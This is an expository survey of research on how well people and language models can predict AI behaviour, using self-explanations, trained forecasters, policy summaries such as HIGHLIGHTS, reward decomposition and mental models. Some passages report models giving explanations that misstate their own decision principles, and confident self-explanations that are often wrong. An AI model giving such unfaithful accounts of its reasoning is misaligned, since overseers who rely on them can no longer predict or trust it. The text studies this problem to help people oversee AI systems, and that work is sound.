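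One of these questions shows why an explanation may not help people predict the model's answer. GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, explaining that the statuettes differ from pins in purpose, shape and weight. In the altered question, the statuettes had been modified to match standard pins in size, shape and weight. GPT-4 had also objected that the game would damage the awards, so readers can't tell from the explanation whether it would then say yes.

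Participants wrote down their reasons for each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches only to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. But a plausible detail could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

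### Language models gain more, partly because of the scoring

The same study gave the prediction task to two language models, and the gains were much larger. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. Unlike the students, these judges could say that they were unable to guess, which the study counted as a wrong answer.

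Much of the gain came from the judges guessing more often. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. It guessed on 56.6% of the questions without explanations and on 91.4% with GPT-4's chain of thought. Its accuracy across all questions rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

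Explanations also reduced anchoring, or predicting that the model will repeat its first answer. The drop was largest when GPT-4's first answer was factually wrong. In those cases, the share of predictions that repeated the first answer fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on follow-ups written by language models. On the four kinds of edited question, it fell by at most 15 points, and in one condition it rose slightly. These figures are for the language-model judges, not the students. Less anchoring doesn't necessarily mean better predictions, because a model that got the first question wrong may give the same answer to the second.

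### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test, with language models as the only predictors. They asked 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make and explain two-way decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether a car should swerve when that would change who dies. Five language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Outside the moral dilemmas, the second case was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two characteristics, such as age and blood pressure. The test therefore involved no deliberate distribution shift.

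A plain simulatability gain is hard to compare across models, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the value is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 gives only 0.18. A value of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

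Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. Without them, the predictors' average accuracy was between 64% and 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations added 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but among the commercial models the gain had no clear relationship with size.

No one can reach a normalized gain of 100% when predicting a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach 77.8%. The measured gain of 35.6% is a little under half of that.

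The normalized gain also differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. That range includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so it isn't exactly the share of explanations that did harm. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men again. Anyone who believed the stated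 principle would have predicted the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

### How much of the gain is about the model itself

Like Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depended on the explanation coming from the model being predicted. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, and by two to three points for the other three families. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically clear, but explanations from a different family still provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

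Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a small change in the case to alter the decision when it didn't. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. The judges of GPT-4's answers had shifted the other way, towards predicting more changes. An explanation may therefore improve accuracy by moving a predictor away from its initial assumption, so the same explanation could help less if a reader starts with a better assumption.

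### A study that found no gain

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a different result with open-ended tasks. They built an automated system that samples a model's responses to real user conversations and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt and samples again to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses explaining a piece of code, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum could return. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change the function's output, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

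Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour. The predictors were five language models, from the fairly weak Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change how often a given behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The explanations came from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. None of the five predictors did better with the explanations than without them.

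The researchers then trained both Qwen models to explain their behaviour, using tens of thousands of the system's findings as examples. The new explanations improved the weaker predictors' accuracy but reduced that of the stronger ones. The explanations gave specific causes in confident terms but were often wrong, and the strongest predictors had already predicted well from the conversation alone.

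### Possible reasons for the conflict

The predictor's strength explains some of the pattern, but not the lack of a gain in the later study. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor, from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalized gains are 34% and 23%, so stronger predictors still benefit, but less, even after allowing for their higher starting accuracy. If the predictor's strength alone explained the results, the untrained explanations should have helped Gemma 3 12B in the later study, but they didn't.

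Distance from the original input also matters. When Mayne and colleagues let the second case differ in up to three or five characteristics, Qwen3-32B's explanations became less useful at each step. An explanation may therefore be less helpful for cases far from the one it was written for. But distance doesn't explain the conflict very well, because many of the edits by Karvonen and colleagues were tiny, such as renaming two inputs, which changes a few characters of a long script.

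The task is the more likely reason, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's record lists a handful of named characteristics, and any change affects one or two of them, so an explanation that mentions the important ones will often cover the change. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause, and an explanation may never mention the one that the edit removes. The selection of cases probably contributes too. The cases in the August study came from a deliberate search for unexpected behaviour, for which the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong, whereas the earlier study used ordinary records. Since the studies differ in the task, the selection of cases and the question put to the predictor, we can't tell from them how much each contributes. But the weak results on moral dilemmas suggest that the subject matters even when the format stays much the same.

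Forecasting how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation is usually closer to the setup of the August study, because forecasters don't have a short list of characteristics that might matter, and they worry most about behaviour they wouldn't expect.

### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted sentences

The form of an explanation can matter more than whether there is one. In Hong and Roth's test on Wikipedia passages, a chain of thought raised the share of exact matches among GPT-5-mini's predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a short post-hoc explanation raised it by only 3 to 4.5. The gain from feature attribution, which pointed out the most influential sentence, fell in between. When another language model rewrote the attributions as fluent prose, the gain was only about two points, so fluency didn't make them more useful.

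The advantage of reasoning doesn't extend to other tasks. On the general-knowledge questions, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations helped the language-model judges about equally. For the Qwen 3 models in the study by Mayne and colleagues, the short explanations were more useful than the raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. Reasoning about a reading passage tends to bring up facts that are also relevant to other questions about that passage.

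Sometimes the model's earlier reasoning already reveals how it will answer a follow-up question. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Predictions like this require careful reading but hardly any understanding of the model.

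### Training a forecaster

Another approach skips the explanation and trains a separate model to make the forecast. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer. Their forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. It receives one question with the target's reasoning and answer, and predicts either how likely the target is to repeat the answer if asked again or how much the answer depends on each part of the question. To produce the training data, the researchers ran the target ten times on each question and, for the forecast about parts of the question, ten more times with each part removed.

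The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put all the cases in the right order and about 0 if they are random. For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.74 on repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22 and 0.27 from reading the same text. On removed parts, the forecaster scored 0.65, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reading does not reveal. Their results support this for repeated answers. When the forecaster no longer received the reasoning of another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32. For removed parts it barely fell, from 0.723 to 0.714, although the paper describes the loss as substantial on both tasks. On the removed-parts task, the forecaster seems to have learned from thousands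 of examples how the target tends to behave, and to need only the question and the answer.

The forecasters did worse on new kinds of question. The researchers trained forecasters for OLMo on two of three datasets (factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems) and tested them on the third. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.65 for removed parts but only 0.005 to 0.24 for repeated answers. Up to about 600 further training steps on the third dataset raised them to 0.64 to 0.85 and 0.19 to 0.54, respectively. That extra training requires running the target many times on the new kind of question, so it is possible only if someone can already produce the situations they want to forecast.

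Karvonen and colleagues likewise trained their two Qwen models to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly, including on conversations from a source not used in training, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8. But in this test, a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B just as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself, and the reverse was also true.

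### What language-model predictors show about people

If an explanation improves a language model's predictions, it must contain something useful to that model. Such tests can also compare models fairly consistently, since the five predictors used by Mayne and colleagues largely agreed on which models' explanations helped most. But a trained forecaster can find information that GPT-5.4 misses in the same text, so a person may also miss information that GPT-5.4 finds.

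In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, GPT-3.5 made the same yes-or-no prediction as the students only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 was the better predictor but agreed with the students slightly less often, in about 57% of cases, so a stronger language model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person.

The same explanations can help some readers and harm others, as the trained explanations did with weak and strong predictors. A person who knows little about a subject might learn from an explanation that tells Claude Opus 4.8 nothing new, while an explanation that helps a language model might not help a person who reads quickly or trusts fluent prose. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested people, so the human evidence here is the two-point gain among 28 students in a study of GPT-4. Newer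 models may give explanations that help people more, but the larger study gives little reason to expect this, since beyond a modest level of ability its more capable models did not produce consistently more useful explanations.

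## Predicting an agent from watching it act

Predicting a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question means choosing once between two options, but an agent that plays a game or drives a car acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. If someone predicts each action with 90% accuracy and their errors are independent, they will get ten in a row right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. In practice, one mistake often leads to others. Someone who expects the agent to pass an obstacle on the left when it goes right will make their next predictions about places the agent never visits.

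Predicting the outcome can still be easier than predicting each step. Someone who can't tell when the CoinRun agent will jump may know that it will finish at the right-hand wall.

Agents also tend to have more options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of the strategy game StarCraft, where a program has an average of about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step. Several of an agent's options may be equally good. For example, an agent heading for the opposite corner of an empty room can set off along either wall, and its choice may depend on a tiny difference between two numbers. A person who knows exactly where the agent is going will still predict the wrong wall about half the time.

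### Partial credit for a near miss

Koujalgi and colleagues score predictions using the agent's own estimates of how good each action is:

loss in value = value of the action the agent took − value of the action the person predicted

A correct prediction loses no points, and neither does predicting an action with the same estimated score as the one the agent chose. In one game, an agent controlled a tank that could attack any of four areas. At the first decision, the agent's estimated scores for the four attacks were 31, −28, −284 and −313 points, and it chose the first. A person who predicted the second attack would lose 31 − (−28) = 59 points, and one who predicted the last would lose 344. Right-or-wrong scoring would treat these two mistakes the same. Random guessing would lose 179.5 points on average.

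Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people who did not study computer science watch an agent play an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, on a board of 36 squares with four in a row to win, and predict four of its moves. Only some of them saw displays of the agent's scores for each square. Just 10, 3 and 3 people correctly predicted the first three moves, while about nine in ten predicted the fourth, which won the game. Since nearly everyone missed the first three moves and most got the fourth, right-or-wrong scoring could not show whether the displays helped. It also missed what people had understood. On the second move, 62% of them picked the same wrong square, which was among the agent's four highest-scoring squares.

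With partial credit, only one of several comparisons showed a difference between the groups. On the first move, people who saw two particular displays together chose squares that the agent ranked an average of 15 places below its own choice, compared with 11 for people who saw no display. This is weak evidence (p = 0.04), since none of the other comparisons showed a difference. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored an older experiment in which 124 people predicted 14 of the tank's attacks, with or without explanations. Neither kind of scoring showed that explanations helped.

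The method was more informative in *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 69 people predicting 17 moves in a similar board game. The study compared two versions of the agent's explanations. The versions differed visibly on six moves when predictions were scored by loss in value, but on only one when they were scored as right or wrong. The revised version included a popular list that accurately showed the agent's top five squares at its previous move. On three of the six moves, the game was still going the same way and the list was usually a good guide. On the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game, and people with the list were significantly more likely to choose a square from it that was no longer good.

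Loss in value can be a misleading score for predictions after a distribution shift, because it relies on values the agent learned in training, which may be wrong in a new situation. Suppose a driving agent has never driven on ice and assigns almost the same value to braking hard and slowing gently. Someone who predicts the wrong action is penalized very little, even if the difference determines whether the car crashes. The method also needs values for both the predicted and the chosen action, so researchers can't use it on a system that outputs only its choice.

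### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

Watching an agent takes time, and most of what it does may be routine, such as sitting in traffic. A policy summary is a small selection of states or clips chosen to convey how an agent behaves in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an influential way of making one. Their algorithm uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. The algorithm works as follows:

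1. It runs the trained agent in a simulator.
2. In each state, it computes the importance, which is the highest Q-value of any available action minus the lowest.
3. It keeps a fixed number of states, and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a state that is more important.
4. It cuts a clip around each state it has kept, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed.

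In the experiments, the algorithm summarized 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man in five clips of 40 steps each. After choosing a state, it skipped the next 50 steps so the clips would not overlap. The most important states can still look alike, so Amir and Amir also made a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

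Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the one that scored better. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Among 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times higher than with randomly chosen clips. If people chose correctly 50% of the time with random clips, for example, odds 2.4 times higher would mean about 70%. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were about three times those with random clips for the basic algorithm, and about five times for the version that selects more varied clips.

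Opening clips were especially misleading when one agent was far better than the other. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on, which viewers mistook for bad play. A person who starts watching an agent from the beginning and runs out of time may make the same mistake.

These experiments show that well-chosen clips help people judge how good an agent is. Participants did not have to predict any actions, a test Amir and Amir leave for future work, and the clips came from the same game the agents would go on to play.

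### What the clips leave out

Suppose an agent plays CoinRun using Q-values, which are invented here for two states. In the first, the agent is at the edge of a pit. In the second, it is on open ground, and someone has moved the coin to a platform just above the agent.

| State | Q-values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a pit | jump 9.0, wait 8.0, walk on 0.0 | 9.0 − 0.0 = 9.0 |
| Coin on a platform above | run right 8.2, jump for the coin 8.0, step back 7.9 | 8.2 − 7.9 = 0.3 |

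If the summary has room for one state, HIGHLIGHTS will choose the pit. Viewers will learn that the agent can jump over pits, but not whether it seeks the coin.

The second state can go missing for two reasons. If the simulator produces only ordinary training levels, the state never comes up. Adding levels with misplaced coins would solve that problem, but the algorithm would still rank the state low and probably discard it, even though it matters most to someone worried about goal misgeneralization. The algorithm measures importance by the agent's own value estimates, and an agent that hasn't learned to seek the coin estimates that ignoring it loses very little.

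Amir and Amir recognize a version of this problem, which is that a poor agent may not rate the states people consider important as important. They suggest combining the values of several agents, which would help in the example if at least one of the others had learned to seek the coin. They also suggest that someone comparing two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently.

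The formula is also sensitive to actions the agent would never consider. Some later studies use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which lowers the importance of the pit from 9.0 to 1.0, because waiting is nearly as good as jumping. The importance of the coin state drops to 0.2, which is still the lowest.

### Copying actions or inferring a goal

Even a good summary shows only a few states, so viewers have to infer what the agent would do in the others. They can find a similar state in the summary and expect the same action, which is called imitation learning when software does it. Or they can work out the agent's goal and predict the actions that would achieve it. The software version of this approach is called inverse reinforcement learning.

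Expecting an agent to repeat its past actions and inferring its goal can lead to different predictions in a new situation. Among viewers who have seen the CoinRun agent only on ordinary levels, those who expect it to repeat its actions will predict that it keeps running right when the coin is on a platform, while those who infer that its goal is the coin will predict a detour. The first prediction is correct for this agent, but it would be wrong for one that did seek the coin.

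*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people predict an agent's actions by copying what it did in similar states or by inferring its goal, and whether a summary should be designed for the method they use. The summaries for copying contained the states whose actions gave the fewest errors when copied to similar states. The summaries for goal inference contained sequences of actions that ruled out as many alternative rewards as possible. For instance, if an agent goes to a blue tile when it could just as easily have gone to a red one, red can't be worth more than blue.

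The 147 participants each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. Some predicted how the agent would treat a simulated HIV patient. It could switch each of two drugs on or off, which gave it four possible actions. The researchers disguised the disease and the drugs so that medical knowledge would not help. Other participants predicted the agent's actions in a 9 × 9 grid of coloured tiles that were worth different numbers of points to it. In the grid, the researchers avoided states in which several actions were equally good. Software made the same predictions, using one method or the other.

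| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |
| People, summary designed for copying | 45% | 38% |
| People, summary designed for goal inference | 33% | 37% |
| Software, summary designed for its method | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Software, summary designed for the other method | 33% | 11–22% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying, typically by matching a patient's blood tests to the examples, and only one person described inferring a goal. A summary designed for goal inference therefore didn't suit them, and their accuracy with it was 12 points lower. The researchers had expected this, since it is hard to plan towards a goal without knowing how the drugs affect the blood tests.

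In the grid, where anyone can see where a step leads, more people inferred a goal (27%) than copied (15%). The rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference overall, but accuracy varied with the method. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who described copying were right 27% of the time, not much better than guessing. Copying works badly in the grid because the best move depends on where the valuable tiles are, not just on the colour under the agent. But people chose their own method, so those who inferred a goal may also have been more careful or more able. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to colour.

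The new states in this study came from the same grid or the same simulated disease, so the test involved no distribution shift. Goal inference could fail under such a shift, even with an ideal summary, because the algorithm stops narrowing down the rewards once every remaining one would make the agent's observed policy the best one in that environment. On ordinary CoinRun levels, that would leave both the coin and the wall as possible goals.

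### Adding explanations to the clips

A clip shows what an agent did but not why, so researchers have tried adding explanations of individual decisions, such as saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a saliency map as a heat map over the agent's view that marks the pixels most important for its decision. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) warned that it was unclear whether these maps usefully explain what agents do. In 2021, Huber and colleagues combined the maps with HIGHLIGHTS summaries and found that the maps added little to people's understanding.

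*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because people find it hard to work out how a highlighted object affects a decision and to follow the highlights in a moving video. For example, if a map highlights a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent may be running away from it or chasing it.

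Septon and colleagues therefore replaced the maps with reward decomposition. They trained agents to estimate a separate Q-value for each kind of reward and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose a driving agent expects 6 points for speed and 3 for lane changes if it accelerates, and 2 for speed and 6 for lane changes if it moves left. It will accelerate, because the totals are 9 and 8, and a bar chart of the four numbers shows that it chose this action for the speed reward.

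Participants in the study compared pairs of rewards and said which one the agent cared about more, or that it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A motorway driving task had 127 participants, and Ms. Pac-Man had 159. Some participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw states sampled at random from the agent's runs. In both groups, some saw the bars as well and some didn't.

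The bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS alone beat random sampling in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the motorway, where the researchers suspect the agents behaved too similarly. Overall, HIGHLIGHTS with bars did no better than random states with bars.

Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars looked more useful when two priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people shown HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 55% ranked these correctly, compared with 44% for random states and bars, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random states alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap widely, so the difference between them may be noise. On a similar question about a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, HIGHLIGHTS raised accuracy from 12% to 30% without bars and from 20%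 to 31% with them. All four groups scored below the one-third expected from guessing, which suggests that the agent's behaviour misled most people.

Better knowledge of an agent's priorities may not help people predict its next action. In the tank experiment, neither type of explanation (saliency maps or reward bars) had a detectable effect on predictions of where the tank would attack. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their own task suited reward bars unusually well, because the bars show the agent's priorities almost directly.

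Reward bars would also be a poor guide to goal misgeneralization, because their labels come from the rewards the developers defined. The CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were highest at the wall, so a bar labelled "coin" would be tall there even if the coin were somewhere else. A viewer could easily take this as evidence that the agent is looking for the coin.

### Summaries for teams of agents

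When several agents work together, viewers also need to know who does what and in which order. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents a method for summarizing the behavior of teams controlled by a single policy that takes in every agent's situation. The method finds the most probable sequence of events and lists the tasks each agent completes along the way.

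In many teams, each agent has its own policy and sees only what is nearby, so the order of some tasks varies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) represents such a team's behaviour as a diagram in which an arrow from one task to another means the first comes before the second. If an arrow goes from "remove the obstacle" to "fight the fire" but none goes to or from "rescue the victim", the rescue could happen at any point.

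Twenty people used both summaries based on these diagrams and separate flowcharts for each agent. They answered six questions with each format, such as which robots were most likely to do a task, or whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the diagram-based summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Everyone had some kind of summary, and the questions were about behaviour that the summaries described. The result shows that people can read the new format more accurately, but it doesn't measure how well they would predict the team's behaviour in a new situation.

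Separate flowcharts can mislead viewers about what agents do together, because each one highlights what a single agent usually does. Suppose robot 1 starts with the fire in 55% of runs and with the obstacle in the rest, while robot 2 starts with the victim in 65% of runs. The robots could still start with the obstacle and the victim in 40% of runs and with the fire and the victim in only 25%, which would make obstacle and victim the better prediction. A viewer of the separate flowcharts would naturally predict fire and victim instead.

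Larger teams are harder to summarize from past runs. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The diagrams shared much of their structure, but no single one could represent the team's usual behavior.

### Following a routine into a new environment

People may also predict behaviour by recognizing a routine, rather than by copying single actions or inferring a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that many everyday predictions rely on routines, such as "wait for the green light, then go". Someone who has recognized a routine can continue it step by step.

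Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs that control a character in a grid containing walls and coloured blocks. One patrols the border, for example, and another carries green blocks to a corner. Ten people acted out their own interpretations of the routines. In a second study, 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a human player and predicted the next five actions. A third study had the same design, but people predicted the programs' actions. There were six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

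The researchers compared people with ROTE, an algorithm in which a language model writes many short programs that might explain the observed steps. ROTE gives more weight to the programs that fit best and runs them to predict what comes next. ROTE did not differ significantly from people when predicting the scripted characters, either on the next action (p = 0.31) or over several actions (p = 0.17), but with samples of this size, a real difference could have gone undetected. When predicting human players, ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up and down, while people did better on clockwise patrols and on goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

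The scripted characters followed short rules that someone had written. A trained neural network may have no such rules, so we can't infer from people's success at predicting the scripted characters how well they would predict a learned policy.

The human participants made all their predictions in the grid they had just been watching, so only the algorithms were tested in a new environment. Each algorithm observed a scripted character for 20 steps in one grid and then predicted its next ten actions in another. ROTE kept the programs and weights from the first grid. It was less accurate than it had been there, but clearly more accurate than the other algorithms, including one trained to imitate actions from a large set of examples.

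Two of the ten programs show why the new grid could be difficult for people too. Both patrol the border clockwise, but one leaves the border to avoid coloured blocks. They can look the same on a grid with no blocks near the border. As with the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, someone who had watched 20 steps along a clear border would have no evidence about what the character would do when it reached a block.

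## Mental models in human-AI teams

Someone who watches clips of an agent only has to answer a researcher's questions about it, but a doctor who gets advice from a classifier has to decide with each patient whether to follow it, and may later find out that the decision was a mistake. Researchers who study such human-AI teams usually describe what the doctor learns as a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behavior.

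The idea of mental models comes from research on how people operate machines. In 1986, Rouse and Morris defined them as what people use to describe a system, explain it and predict what it will do. The psychologist Donald Norman had observed in 1983 that people's actual models are incomplete and unstable, and that people care more about whether the models are useful than whether they are accurate. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) repeats his example of people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than necessary. Because this always works, they have no reason to question their belief that the extra presses are needed.

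Norman also distinguished a user's mental model from the researcher's model of that mental model. Researchers can't observe what a person believes about a system, so they infer it from what the person says, does or predicts, and the three don't always agree.

### Trust, reliance and shared mental models

A mental model is a set of beliefs about a system. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, and reliance is the act of depending on it. A doctor may know which patients a classifier misclassifies, dislike using it, and still follow its advice on a busy day.

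Teammates have a shared mental model when they understand their task and each other similarly enough to expect the same things. A shared model can still be wrong, and two pilots who misremember a procedure in the same way will coordinate smoothly but do the wrong thing. In human teams, similarity is associated with better results. It predicted performance in a field study of 71 military combat teams, for example. But a 2022 review of research on human-AI teams by Andrews and colleagues found that no study had yet shown a quantitative link between shared mental models and better team performance. One study had relied on people's own ratings of how well they and a virtual agent understood each other. Another had given robots a common store of knowledge without measuring what their human partner believed.

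It is also unclear what an AI system would contribute to a shared model. A classifier that advises a doctor, for example, has no model of the doctor. Most experiments therefore measure only the person's model of the AI. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) studies a person in charge of two AI agents and describes how the agents work together less well when their models are incompatible.

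### Knowing how a system works

People can know how to use a system without knowing how it works. Researchers call the first kind of knowledge a functional mental model and the second a structural one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out that knowing when a system makes mistakes is different from both.

Knowing what information a program has may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) describe WordBot, a program that gives one-word hints in a guessing game. It can draw on a database of common knowledge with plenty of facts about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Someone who knew this would expect good hints for the word "Paris", but WordBot's hints were "city", "usa" and "plant".

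*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people can learn a structural model quickly and whether it helps them. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio service that chose songs for them. They could correct its choices by rating songs or by telling it to prefer or avoid music that fitted certain descriptions. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. A randomly chosen group had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it judged whether artists were similar from the words people write about them.

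The researchers used a test that was close to a prediction task. Each of its six questions described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. A right answer added 1 to 4 points, depending on the person's confidence, and a wrong answer subtracted the same number, so scores could range from −24 to +24. Random guessing with the lowest confidence would average −3.

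People who had the longer tutorial scored higher than those who had the short introduction, both immediately afterwards (p = 0.004) and five days later (p < 0.001). Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so people had learned little from using the service that the questions could detect. Yet those who had the short introduction became more confident that they understood the service. Their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's.

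### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied how sound and how complete explanations were. They call an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system.

The researchers' music recommender found listeners with similar taste, took artists from those listeners' favourites, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computer science background received up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. To make an explanation less sound, the researchers replaced the real trees with a single tree that imitated them, or with a rule about one feature, such as loudness. To make it less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out other information, such as an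 overview of the process.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best mental models |
| Medium | Medium | One imitation tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the weakest models |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Weak models, more trust |
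| Low | High | One-feature rule | 15 | Yes | Second-best average, least trust |

The researchers scored each participant's mental model of the recommender by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and rescaling the result to 0–10. The best score was 8.4. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People given highly complete explanations mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others. Explanations that were sound but not complete raised more questions than they answered, apparently because people spent their time on the complicated trees and neglected the rest.

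The group with unsound but complete explanations shows why trust is a poor measure of understanding. Its members had the second-best mental models on average, but three of them trusted their explanations less than anyone else in the study. They had correctly noticed that a rule about loudness alone could not fully explain the system's behavior.

Every participant at some point believed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a full list of its inputs. With four or five people in each group, the differences between groups are suggestive at best. The study also measured what people said about the recommender and didn't test whether those with better mental models could predict the next song.

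### Learning where a system fails

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by the answer the system gives. A doctor who knows a classifier's error boundary can tell when to overrule it without knowing how it works.

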